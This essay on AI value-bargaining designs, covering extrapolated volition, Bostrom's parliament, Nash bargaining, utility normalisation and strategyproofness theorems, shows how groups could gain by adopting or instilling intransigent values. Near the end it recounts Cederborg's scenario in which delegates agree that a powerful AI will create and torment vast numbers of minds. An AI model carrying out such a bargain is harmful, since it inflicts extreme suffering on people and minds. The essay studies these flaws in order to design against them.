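# Designing AI value bargaining so that adopting intransigent values does not pay

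## How uncompromising values win a better bargain

Value bargaining is a method proposed in AI safety for deciding what a very powerful AI should do when the people it serves want different things. Each person is represented by a simulated delegate that argues for their values. The delegates bargain, and the AI acts on the agreement they reach. The method is attractive because no group of programmers has to choose whose morality wins. But the terms of a bargain depend on what each party would accept, and in many versions of the method, a person who counts almost any compromise as no better than no agreement ends up with more than an accommodating person does. People who foresee this have a reason to become uncompromising, or to raise their children to be.

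### Extrapolated volition and the parliament of delegates

The delegates bargain over people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and reasoned better. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but fail to help him. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's extrapolated volition wherever people's extrapolated wishes agree. This would not be a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted a design that would give people alive today no motive to fight over how the AI starts out. If hardening their values won them a better bargain, people would have such a motive and could act on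 it through conversion and upbringing.

The delegates come from work on a different problem, how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed an imaginary parliament, as a metaphor and not a finished theory. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability that the person gives it, and the delegates trade support across issues and then vote. They believe that an action with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of happening, so even a small bloc has votes worth trading for, but the parliament always takes the action with the most votes. Someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism would then live mostly for themselves, but might donate part of their income to reducing existential risk, because the utilitarian delegates would give up everything else for it. A later working paper, *The parliamentary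 approach to moral uncertainty*, developed the idea around proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning really is its share of the vote.

Yudkowsky later applied Bostrom's parliament to people instead of moral theories. His 2016 article for the online reference work Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, uses the model to explain how a minority could protect what it cares about most. He argued that a vegan need not seize control of the AI to save animals, because most people would get little out of hurting them and a small group that strongly objected should be decisive. But people and religious movements, unlike a theory such as utilitarianism, can become more stubborn because they expect a parliament.

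### The Nash bargaining solution

Measuring how much stubbornness is worth requires a definite rule for what the delegates agree on. The usual choice comes from Nash (1950), *The Bargaining Problem*. It uses utility functions, which assign higher numbers to outcomes a party prefers and value a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. The zero and unit of such a function are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Nash set the zero at the no-agreement outcome, which is what each party gets, or is assumed to get, if bargaining fails. He then required that no other available deal be better for both parties, that the parties gain equally if their positions are symmetrical, and that removing options they would not have chosen anyway leave the result unchanged. The only rule that meets all three conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the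 product of the parties' gains over the no-agreement outcome.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By each boy's own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and the product of 60 is the largest any trade can give. The unequal gains are not a defect, because the theory provides no way to compare Bill's 12 with Jack's 5. If Jack had multiplied all his valuations by ten, every product would have grown tenfold and the same trade would still have had the largest. Under this rule, a party therefore gains nothing by caring more about everything, but it can change the trade by changing the zero point from which its gains are measured.

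Designers can also give parties unequal bargaining weights, so that one party's values count for more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, raise each party's gain to the power of its weight, then multiply the results. They also note the source of the difficulty, which is that a party bargains from a stronger position when it stands to gain little from agreement compared with disagreement.

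### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two groups, A and B, must divide 100 units of something both want, such as land or energy. Each values units linearly, so 60 units are worth twice as much as 30, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If B's share is *x*, the product of the gains is *x*(100 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 50, so each group gets half.

Now B's members come to hold different values. Any share up to a floor *f* is worthless to them, and only units above it count. B's gain is then *x* − *f*, and the delegates look for the division that maximises

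(100 − *x*)(*x* − *f*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 100 − *x* = *x* − *f*, so B's share is *x* = (100 + *f*)/2. With a floor of 80, B gets 90 units and A gets 10. The delegates give B the 80 units it treats as non-negotiable and split the remaining 20 evenly. Each unit B adds to its floor raises its share by half a unit, until the floor reaches all 100 units.

Giving the groups unequal weights does little to prevent this. If B has weight *w* and A has 1 − *w*, the same calculation gives B a share of *f* + *w*(100 − *f*). A group with a tenth of the total weight gets 10 units if its values are flexible but 82 if it has a floor of 80, because the weights apply only to the 20 units above the floor.

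Nash allowed the parties to agree on lotteries, which can change the result. Suppose B, with its floor of 80, regards a share of 30 as exactly as good as no deal. Then the delegates can improve on the 90–10 split by tossing a coin for all 100 units. A expects 50 units from the toss. B expects 10, half of the 20 units it counts above its floor, so the product rises from 100 to 500. B's expected share is 50 units, the same as before it became stubborn. So B gets 90 only if the rules exclude lotteries or if B counts a share below its floor as worse than no deal, as people might who would rather see a holy site stand empty than share it. Such a group would reject a coin toss that might leave it with nothing. Allowing lotteries therefore removes the gain from the milder kind of floor but not from the harsher kind.

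A can adopt a floor too. If A has a floor of *g*, B's share becomes (100 + *f* − *g*)/2, so equal floors cancel out, as long as they fit within the total. Two floors of 60 need 120 units, but there are only 100, so no division gives both groups more than their floors. With the harsher kind of floor, no lottery does either, so bargaining fails and both get nothing.

| | A stays flexible | A adopts a floor of 60 |
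|---|---|---|
| B stays flexible | A 50, B 50 | A 80, B 20 |
| B adopts a floor of 60 | A 20, B 80 | A 0, B 0 |

Game theorists call this pattern Chicken. A group does better by hardening if its opponent is flexible (80 units instead of 50) and by staying flexible if its opponent has hardened (20 instead of nothing). If neither group can see what the other will do and each chooses at random, in equilibrium each hardens with probability 0.6. Both then harden 36% of the time, and each group expects 32 units, compared with 50 if both stayed flexible.

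Models of evolving populations show a similar mix of private advantage and shared waste. Little and Zeitzoff (2017) added evolving preferences to a standard model of bargaining between adversaries and found that "irrationally" tough preferences bring better bargains but also more wasteful conflict. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, showed that toughness survives in a two-stage version of a game in which both sides state demands, even though almost all of the gains may be wasted. But Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, found that the population settles at a moderate degree of toughness under one important class of bargaining procedures. None of these models includes an AI or a single bargain that decides everything, and a one-time bargain over the whole future would not give moderation the time to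 evolve that repeated encounters do.

### Adopting values is different from lying about them

Economists have mostly studied a neighbouring problem, that of bargainers who misreport what they want. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel 1981) analyses a game in which two agents each choose a utility function to claim, and a bargaining rule then divides the goods as if the claims were true. For a single good, the known result is an equal split. The Nash solution favours the less cautious bargainer, so both sides claim to be as incautious as the rules allow. This result depends partly on the rules, which let agents claim only concave, increasing utility functions, roughly those of people who never prefer a gamble to its average result. Agents therefore can't claim a utility function that treats everything below some floor as worthless.

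An AI that could read people's values directly would make lying about them pointless. If B's members still valued every unit and merely announced a floor of 80, the AI would detect the lie and give them 50. Strategic adoption, which means coming to hold values sincerely because holding them will win a better bargain, involves no lie to detect. By the time the AI reads their values, B's members really do have a floor of 80, so they would turn down 70 units and feel wronged by the offer.

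Reading values perfectly makes adopting uncompromising ones more attractive. In Poulsen's work on the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing, evolution eliminates tough responders as long as the proposer cannot directly observe their commitment to rejecting low offers. Heifetz and Segev likewise assume an opponent who observes the bargainer's toughness and adjusts to it. A delegate built from an accurate reading of someone's mind automatically shows opponents how tough that person is, without the doubt that surrounds a human negotiator's claim to be unable to concede more.

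The most general result of this kind comes from *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), which proves that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences away from its real payoffs, some degree of distortion raises those payoffs. A slight distortion barely lowers the player's payoff directly, because it moves the player only a little away from its best choice, but it usually has a non-negligible effect on how others play. Likewise, in the 100-unit example, B loses nothing by refusing shares below the floor because nobody ends up offering one. The theorem covers only games in which players choose their own actions from a continuous range, and the helpful distortion may be towards softness. An AI that computes an agreement from a formula is not playing such a game, so the theorem is a strong reason to be suspicious of bargaining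 rules but does not prove that all of them must fail.

Extrapolation would remove some adopted values by itself, but others could survive it. Yudkowsky's Arbital page describes someone who wants green shoes outlawed and believes the motive is kindness, until a full view of their own emotions shows them the bitterness behind it. A floor that rests on a false belief, or on a motive its holder would disown, may disappear in the same way. But a person can know why they took up a value and stand by it now, and someone raised in a creed may still hold it after any amount of reflection. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal counts the desires that a person would want counted, which for a convert include the new ones.

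Participants in a 2011 online discussion, *CEV-inspired models*, were already having trouble with this distinction. One suspected that people would have a reason to modify their own utility functions under any scheme that ignored how those functions came about. Another asked how far back a scheme should trace their origins, and whether his children should benefit if he genetically altered their utility functions in the womb.

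### Who gains, and how to test a design

Once B's members have converted, 90 units is only 10 above no deal on their new scale, and another group holds 10 units that they think should be theirs. The deal is a win for their earlier selves, who valued every unit and would have been content with 50. Often the winner is somebody else. Parents who want their family or their faith to have a large share of the future can raise children who will accept nothing less, though the children never made a strategic choice. Leaders of a movement can instil the same values in their followers while keeping more flexible values themselves. Heifetz and colleagues' model allows for this kind of transmission, since successful people's descendants may inherit their preferences through education as well as genetically.

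The gain from stubbornness therefore has to be measured by a person's original values. It is the utility, under those values, of the outcome the AI would bring about if the person adopted intransigent values, minus the utility of the outcome if they kept their original ones, with everyone else's values unchanged. A good design keeps this gain at zero or below. For children and followers, the original values that count are those of whoever shaped their values. Under the plain Nash solution, a floor of 80 gives a gain of 90 − 50 = 40 units, and a floor of *f* gives *f*/2, so the solution fails this test for any floor above zero.

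If A already has a floor of 60, B loses 20 units by adopting one too, but the Nash solution still fails because it rewards whichever side adopts a floor first. A design that never rewards intransigence can also be a bad one. An AI that gave each group half of everything, whatever its members valued, would meet that standard, but it would lose the gains from trade between people who want different things, which are the reason to bargain.

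An AI that ignores all floors also harms sincere holdouts, people who did not adopt their intransigent values for advantage. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay gives the example of people who care so strongly about individual rights that they would give infants their own private universes, no matter what the majority of extrapolated volitions wanted. He thought the idea mistaken but did not doubt that someone might hold it honestly. Suppose the AI gives B 50 units whatever B's floor is. If B would have adopted intransigent values for advantage, they see that doing so is pointless, stay flexible and receive 50, which is a fair half by their own values. If B is a sincere holdout with a floor of 80, the rule cannot deter them, and they also receive 50, which by their values is worse than no agreement.

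Present values alone do not distinguish a value adopted to gain bargaining power from one held for other reasons. The note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023 singles out people who want to do harm "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic", but an adopted value is genuine now even though it began as a tactic. The same page describes protecting the vegan by letting a strongly opposed minority prevail, and someone who adopted that opposition last year to get a better bargain would prevail in the same way.

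Stubbornness can pay through several parts of a design, and closing one route leaves the others open.

- The common scale, meaning the rule that makes different people's utilities comparable before the AI combines them. One simple rule sets each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0 and adds up the results. A participant in *CEV-inspired models* pointed out that people could then flatten the two ends of their utility function, so that it rises more steeply around the outcomes they expect to get. The Nash product ignores a mere change of units, but it does not stop this move. Flattening the lower end makes small shares worth no more than no agreement, which is a floor of the milder kind, and that pays whenever the rules exclude lotteries.
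- The floor, which works under the Nash product because it shifts the point from which the AI measures a person's gain.
- The no-agreement outcome. In an ordinary negotiation it is a fact about the world, whereas for imaginary delegates, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe of moral theories, somebody has to select it. If, for instance, one person drawn by lot would decide everything, then anyone who comes to want terrible things makes disagreement frightening for everybody else.
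- Weight and head count. In the weighted Nash product the exponents of people with identical values simply add up, so a movement that doubles its membership by conversion or childbearing doubles its pull, provided each new member brings a full weight. A rule that gives more influence to firmer conviction adds to this. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay has wishes count for more when "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy" stand behind them, though he doubted in the same text whether such rules belonged in the starting design.
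- Timing. The table of floors favours whichever group hardens first and lets the other see it, because the latecomer's best reply is to stay flexible and take 20. Once people expect an AI to read their values on some future date, each movement has a reason to harden early and in public, and if two of them do so at about the same time, both are left with nothing.

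## Choose the aggregation rule and the common scale

Even an AI that has read everyone's values accurately needs a rule for turning billions of utility functions into one decision. Most proposals add them up, because of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about Pareto-efficient outcomes, where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. According to *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, when everyone agrees on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, a Pareto-efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities. So a designer who wants efficiency mostly has to choose the weights. But the weights are meaningless until the utilities share a unit, and each person's utility function has an arbitrary unit.

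Adding people's raw utilities would invite abuse. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an online discussion of extrapolated volition and voting theory, Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if an AI added utilities without scaling them. One participant answered that somebody could gather a group of people, brainwash them into some set of values and turn them into utility monsters, whose wants are so intense that they swamp everyone else's. A common scale stops people from gaining by caring more about everything, but it is much less effective at stopping them from gaining by caring about different things.

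### Best outcome 1, worst outcome 0

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, opened the 2011 discussion *CEV-inspired models* by proposing the zero-to-one scale. On this scale, a person's utility is one if the AI works entirely for them and zero if it works entirely against them. Economists call adding up utilities on such a scale relative utilitarianism, a name that *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) credits to Dhillon and Mertens. The same paper notes that the scaling prevents people from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities. But a person can still gain by flattening the ends of their utility function, as a small example shows.

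Suppose A and B face four options. X is A's favourite, Z is B's favourite, Y is a compromise that both like fairly well, and W is worthless to both.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's utility | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B's utility | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Total if B comes to value Y at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Total if A also comes to value Y and Z at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

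Under A's and B's original values, the AI picks Y. If B comes to see Y as worthless, Z wins. By their original values, B gains 0.4 from stubbornness, rising from 0.6 to 1, while A drops from 0.7 to 0.1. If A then comes to see both Y and Z as worthless, X and Z tie and the AI tosses a coin. By their original values, A now expects 0.55 and B expects 0.5, so both are worse off than with Y.

Under the Nash solution, floors create a game of Chicken, in which the best reply to a hardened opponent is to stay flexible. Here, by contrast, A gets 0.1 by staying flexible and 0.55 by hardening, so one side's hardening gives the other a reason to harden too. A would do slightly better by coming to like Y as much as X while still seeing Z as worthless. That makes a three-way tie, worth 0.6 to A and 0.53 to B, but both would have got more from Y.

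The zero-to-one scale also gives weight to outcomes that will never happen. A participant in the 2011 discussion imagined Alice and Bob, who both like cookies, though Bob also hates whippings. Because being whipped is the worst outcome on Bob's scale, a cookie moves him a smaller fraction of the way from worst to best, and Alice gets more cookies although nobody intends to whip anyone. Bob would gain if he stopped minding whippings. Another participant suggested discarding inefficient outcomes before setting the scale. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) similarly sets each person's 0 and 1 using only the efficient outcomes.

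That change reduces what B can gain by hardening, but does not always eliminate the gain. It does in the four-option example. Once B values Y at 0, Y is no longer efficient, A's scale runs from Z at 0 to X at 1, and X and Z tie. B expects 0.5 from the coin toss, which is less than Y gave. But B can still gain if there is a second compromise, V, which A values at 0.5 and B at 0.75. The AI picks Y if both keep their original values. If B comes to value Y at 0, the AI picks V, and B gains 0.15.

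The Nash bargaining solution multiplies utilities instead of adding them. In this example, B gains under it by hardening a little but loses by hardening completely. Take the original four options, let W be the no-agreement outcome, and allow lotteries. The Nash solution is then Y. If B comes to value Y at 0.4, the solution becomes a lottery that picks Y with probability 3/4 and Z with probability 1/4. This gives A 0.55 and, by B's original values, gives B 0.7, which is more than B gets from Y. If B comes to value Y at 0, the solution becomes a lottery that picks X with probability 4/9 and Z with probability 5/9. By B's original values that is worth 0.56, which is less than B gets from Y.

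A designer has little room to avoid these problems by choosing a quite different unit. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) works out which common units let us compare and sum expected-utility preferences. Every such unit is a scaled expected utility, the logarithm of one, or a mixture of the two. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying, so the rules in the example already include both unmixed cases.

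### Equal variance, and the person with one wish

The zero-to-one scale depends only on the outcomes a person ranks best and worst. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that this gives too much power to anyone who sorts all outcomes into two categories. In their example, which concerns moral theories, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarianism whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. On a zero-to-one scale, the lie is as bad by the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are by the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth. She would have to even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

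They propose giving every utility function the same variance, the average squared distance of its values from their mean. One argument is geometrical. A utility function over *n* options is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and its distance from the nearest function that is indifferent between all options is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Equal variance therefore puts every utility function equally far from indifference. Their other argument extends the idea of voting power. When we don't know what the other parties want, giving any one party a little extra weight should improve the decision by the same expected amount on that party's own scale, and only equal variance achieves this.

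Armstrong wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the variance scale somewhat resists strategic distortion when a party does not know what the others want, though he said he did not fully understand the result. In the four-option example, B knows what A wants, and the variance scale gives no protection. After B comes to value Y at 0, the scaled totals are 2.55 for Z and 2.41 for X, so Z wins as before.

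The scale does much worse when there are many options. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, imagines a man named Bob who values exactly one option and sees all the others as equally worthless. Suppose there are *n* options, with Bob's favourite at 1 and the rest at 0. The variance is (*n* − 1)/*n*², so dividing by the standard deviation stretches the gap between his favourite and everything else to

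*n*/√(*n* − 1),

which is very nearly √*n*. With 10,000 options his one wish counts for 100, and with a million options it counts for 1,000. Someone whose utilities are spread evenly from worst to best has a gap of only about 3.5 between the two, however many options there are.

Even if eight billion such people all thought Bob's favourite the worst possible outcome, their combined opposition would come to about 28 billion. Bob outvotes them once there are about 8 × 10²⁰ options, and seventy independent yes-or-no choices about the future are enough to produce that many. An AI would face far more. Cederborg's list of options includes designs for a successor AI in which each person's delegate has anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes, and varying the votes of just two delegates gives about 10⁴⁰ designs. He points out that the problem hardly arises in the scale's original use, where one person chooses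 among a few actions they are already considering. MacAskill and colleagues discuss two similar scales, based on average absolute differences instead of squared ones. Cederborg finds that Bob wins on those too, and with fewer options, because his peak grows in proportion to *n*.

No real person is exactly like Bob, but people can become more like him. If someone finds a share *p* of all options acceptable and the rest equally bad, the gap between the two groups on the variance scale is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The gap is 2 for someone who accepts half of all options and about 1,000 for someone who accepts one in a million. A movement could therefore multiply its members' influence by teaching them to insist on ever more exact details of the world they want. The zero-to-one scale at least prevents this, since no person can shift the comparison between two options by more than 1.

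The variance scale has two further problems. Armstrong shows that adding an exact copy of an existing option can change this scale but not the zero-to-one scale. Someone would therefore have to decide whether two futures that differ only in the colour of an ink count as one option or two, and that decision would change how much weight each person's values get. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies deals between agents that cannot contact one another, also gives a case in which a compromise on the variance scale leaves one party worse off than no deal would.

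A commenter on Armstrong's essay preferred to make a dollar worth the same to everyone, so that remote catastrophes would not affect the scale, but saw that this could go badly wrong for a theory that does not care about dollars. The problem is serious for stubborn people. If a group would not give up a holy site for any sum, making its dollar worth as much as everyone else's gives its claim to the site almost infinite weight. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky suggested picturing an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend, which would at least limit what any one person could bid. Of the scales considered so far, the zero-to-one scale is the best starting point for a designer worried about stubbornness, because it limits what one person can gain by adopting more stubborn values. Taking the 0 and 1 from efficient outcomes can tighten that limit.

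### What the theorems rule out

Whether a better rule could remove the gain entirely is closely related to whether a voting rule can be strategyproof, meaning that nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) summarises the main results. Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 independently showed that, when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, a strategyproof rule that involves no chance must either always follow one fixed person or make some options impossible to choose.

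Letting the rule use lotteries adds little. Gibbard showed in 1977 that random dictatorship, which draws one person by lot and chooses their favourite option, is the only strategyproof rule that treats everyone equally and is certain to choose an option if everybody ranks it first. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the result to rules whose lotteries range over sets of options.

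Gibbard's rules use only rankings, whereas an AI that reads minds would also know how strongly people prefer one option to another. Hylland (1980) considered rules that use strength of preference and reached the same result, so the extra information does not help. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) reports that when people may be indifferent between options, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are weak random dictatorships, which pick someone by lot and then choose from among that person's favourites.

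Armstrong gives a short proof of a similar result for two people in *In the Pareto world, liars prosper*. He assumes a rule that always picks an efficient outcome, possibly a lottery, and that treats the two equally whenever their positions mirror each other. Each option is a pair of numbers, the first for person *x* and the second for person *y*.

In one problem the options are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.95, 0.95), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55), and the rule must choose (0.95, 0.95). In another they are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.55, 0.55), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the rule must choose (0.55, 0.55). Now suppose that in the first problem *y* claims to value the 0.95 compromise at only 0.4. Suppose that in the second problem *x* claims to value the option worth 0.6 at 0.95 and the option worth 0.4 at 0.6. Both claims turn the problem into the same list:

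(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.95, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6), (0.55, 0.55).

On this list every efficient outcome is a lottery either between (0, 1) and (0.95, 0.4) or between (0.95, 0.4) and (1, 0), counting the endpoints, and the rule has to choose one of these. If it chooses a lottery of the first kind, other than (0.95, 0.4) itself, *y* really gets more than 0.95 and so has gained by lying. If it chooses one of the second kind, *x* really gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55 and so has gained.

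Person *y* lies by disparaging a compromise, much as B did with Y, while *x* lies by exaggerating a liking for two middling options. Armstrong's proof shows that an efficient and even-handed rule must reward at least one of these lies, but it leaves open whether some rule could reward only exaggerated enthusiasm. A rule that rewards some lies might therefore still give no advantage to stubbornness.

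### From lying to adopting

These theorems about lying also apply to an AI that reads values accurately, even though no one can lie to it successfully. An aggregation rule turns a list of utility functions into an outcome. The gain from adopting stubborn values is calculated the same way as the gain from lying, with the original function in place of the true one and the adopted function in place of the claimed one. The rule receives the same two lists in both cases and returns the same two outcomes. So whenever someone would gain by lying, they would gain as much by sincerely adopting the values they would have claimed, as long as those values survive extrapolation and the rule ignores how people came by their values.

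In practice, adopting values is harder than lying about them. Lying takes almost no effort, but adopting a new creed may take years and end friendships, so a small gain will not tempt many people. Parents who instil a creed in their children avoid much of this burden because the children bear it. Adoption is also less precise. Armstrong agreed with a commenter that a successful liar must know both the other party's utility function and the options available. A liar could work out from these that claiming a value of 0.4 for Y is advantageous under the Nash solution and claiming 0 is not, but no preacher can instil a value of exactly 0.4. People are also more limited in what they can come to want than in what they can claim to want.

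Adopted values are also harder to undo than pretended ones. If A and B were only pretending to hate Y, they could stop once they saw that it had led to a coin toss, and go back to Y as the compromise. If their values have really changed, both now consider Y worthless and value the coin toss at 0.5, so they will refuse to go back, even though their earlier selves would both have preferred Y. People who foresee that they will stop caring about their old goals may be reluctant to adopt intransigent values. That reluctance gives some protection against people hardening themselves, but much less against leaders who harden only their followers.

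### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship is immune to stubbornness because it picks one person by lot and implements their favourite outcome. Coming to hate every compromise therefore has no effect, and the only effect of coming to prefer a different favourite is that, if picked, the person gets something their original self liked less. Random dictatorship behaves quite differently when it serves as the no-agreement outcome of a bargain.

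As a decision rule, it is very inefficient. In the four-option example it picks X or Z with equal probability, which gives A an expected utility of 0.55 and B 0.5, while Y would give them 0.7 and 0.6. Mutual hardening leads to the same coin toss under the zero-to-one sum, so the rule avoids an arms race by imposing the race's result from the start. It also gives no one a reason to soften. If A and B both came to like Y best, they would get it for certain and both be better off, but if only A did, A's expected utility would fall from 0.55 to 0.4.

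Random dictatorship is wasteful because it ignores second choices. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) observes that random dictatorships have a large variance and fail to find good compromises. The variance is alarming for a single decision about the whole future, because a group of 1% that wanted to punish everybody else would have a 1% chance of doing it, with no appeal. Lederer notes that every strategyproof lottery rule has some chance of choosing an option that all but one person rank last.

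A rule can also be immune if the designer gives up the guarantee that a unanimous favourite wins. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) explains that Gibbard's 1977 theorem allows any random mixture of strategyproof rules that depend on one person's ranking and strategyproof rules that can choose only between two fixed options. An AI could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them, settling ties with a coin flip. In the example, this makes X, Y and Z equally likely and gives A 0.6 and B 0.53, which is better for both than random dictatorship. But it does well only because someone has already reduced the future to four options, three of them good for someone. If the AI drew two futures at random from all the possible ones, both would almost certainly be bad, and if someone first drew up a short list, that person would hold much of the power.

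Lederer relaxes the requirement so that a rule need only be strategyproof for people with certain kinds of utility function. One of his rules chooses an option outright if all but *k* people rank it first and otherwise uses random dictatorship. It is strategyproof for anyone whose gap between first and second choice is at least *k* times the gap between second and last. A's gap is 0.3 between X and Y and 0.7 between Y and W, so A fails the condition even for *k* = 1, and so does B. Lederer also proves that if people may be nearly indifferent between their top two options, no efficient and strategyproof rule can do much better than random dictatorship at favouring popular options. Rules of this kind work among people who care far more about their first choice than about anything else, and those people are already close to being holdouts. The rules give little help to people who would happily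 accept Y.

### Questions with a single dimension

The impossibility theorems assume that people may rank the options in any order, but some questions allow less variety. Suppose five people must decide what percentage of a region to leave wild, and their ideal figures are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. Each likes the result less the further it moves from their ideal in either direction, which economists call having single-peaked preferences. Here the AI can choose the median ideal, 30, and nobody gains by changing their values.

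If the person who wants 60 became a fanatic who wants 100, the median would stay at 30. They could move it only by coming to want less than 30, and that would move it further from 60. If the AI took the average instead, the same conversion would raise the result from 42 to 50. The median is also efficient, since any move away from 30 hurts the person whose ideal is 30, so on questions like this a designer does not have to give up efficiency to get immunity.

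A rule can protect against liars by rejecting any report that is not single-peaked, but an AI cannot stop people from adopting all-or-nothing values. The median rule still works when a group adopts such values, as long as the group's original values were single-peaked. The rule uses only each person's ideal figure, so a change in values can only move that ideal, and people whose original values were single-peaked cannot gain by moving it. People whose original values were not single-peaked might gain. For example, someone who most wants a holy site all for their own faith, but would rather see it empty than shared, might benefit from coming to want it empty.

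The rule suits questions such as how quickly to use up a fixed stock of resources, or how much risk to accept in settling new places, if people's views on them are single-peaked. It does not suit dividing 100 units between two groups, because each group's ideal is to have everything, so the median gives all 100 units to the larger group.

The median also ignores how much people care. On a single-peaked question, the median beats every other option in a head-to-head vote, so Cederborg's objection to AIs that always choose such an option applies to it. If 51% of people agreed about everything and mildly preferred that the AI hurt the other 49%, the AI would do it, however strongly the 49% objected. Splitting the future into many separate questions would make the rule usable more often, but each question would then be settled separately. A vegan who would accept almost any policy on wild land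 in return for an end to factory farming could not make that trade.

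## Choose what happens if no agreement is reached

The vegan who would give up her say over wild land to end factory farming needs a bargain to make that trade, and any bargain needs a no-agreement outcome, which delegates compare with each offer. The example of 100 units assumed that both groups get nothing if bargaining fails, but a designer can choose a different outcome. That choice determines how much a group gains by refusing compromises or making threats.

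Suppose that without a deal A would get *a* units and B would get *b*, and that a deal gives them *T* units to divide. If B's share is *x*, the Nash solution maximises (*T* − *x* − *a*)(*x* − *b*), which gives

*x* = *b* + (*T* − *a* − *b*)/2.

Each group gets what it would have had without a deal plus half the surplus, meaning the extra units the deal creates. If B adopts a floor *f*, *f* replaces *b* in this calculation. B's share still grows with its floor as before, but only until *f* = *T* − *a*, because A would rather have no deal than accept less than *a*. So B can gain at most half the surplus by refusing compromises.

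Threats work by lowering *a*, A's payoff without a deal. If B comes to want things that would leave A worse off without a deal, each unit A stands to lose adds half a unit to B's share, until that share reaches the total. A good no-agreement outcome therefore leaves little surplus to bargain over, and nobody can make it worse for others by changing what they want.

### Why the parliament uses a random draw

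The delegates in Bostrom's parliament believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In Yudkowsky's version, which applies the parliament to people, the delegates assume that one person's vote, drawn at random, will decide everything. The draw never happens, because the AI carries out whatever the delegates agree on. But they compare every offer with the draw, which makes it the no-agreement outcome, or random-dictator baseline.

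The draw has the advantage of giving minorities bargaining power, and larger minorities can win larger concessions. Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that under the draw, a 51% majority that wanted to hurt the other 49% would back down at once, because a minority that got no concessions would vote for its own favourite outcome and might win.

The draw also removes most of the gain from adopting a floor. When A and B are equally large and divide 100 units, each expects 50 from the draw. Agreement doesn't increase the total, so A's delegate refuses any deal worth less than 50 to A, whatever floor B adopts. If A dislikes risk, though, it would accept fewer than 50 units to avoid the gamble, so B could still gain by holding out.

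### Fanatics and heretics

The problem with the draw went unnoticed for years. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg imagines a tiny number of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. They are not bluffing, because they believe heretics deserve it. He assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly and that the parliament votes only once, on which successor AI to build.

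The fanatics' delegates believe that even a few votes for the maximum punishment have some chance of bringing it about, so they will vote for it unless someone offers them something better. The heretics' delegates also believe those votes could succeed, and they know that a clever AI could devise a punishment worse than anything a human could imagine. A small chance of that frightens them more than a large chance of a lesser punishment, so they offer to vote for the lesser one if the fanatics will do the same. The fanatics accept because they prefer a large chance of the lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum.

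The lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, provided the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

In a variant he gave in reply to a commenter, half of the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics spare them in return for their conversion and votes, and the AI punishes the other half. The fanatics then gain recruits as well as concessions, because heretics fear the draw.

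The advantage does not depend on religion. Cederborg describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who sound the same in any debate. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff assumes that other people would protect animals if they were better informed, and when he learns that many would still choose meat after full reflection, he decides that they deserve punishment. In the parliament, Jeff has far more power than a large number of people like Todd. The example counts against Yudkowsky's argument about the vegan, because the draw that lets a small group protect animals also gives most of the power to the member who wants revenge.

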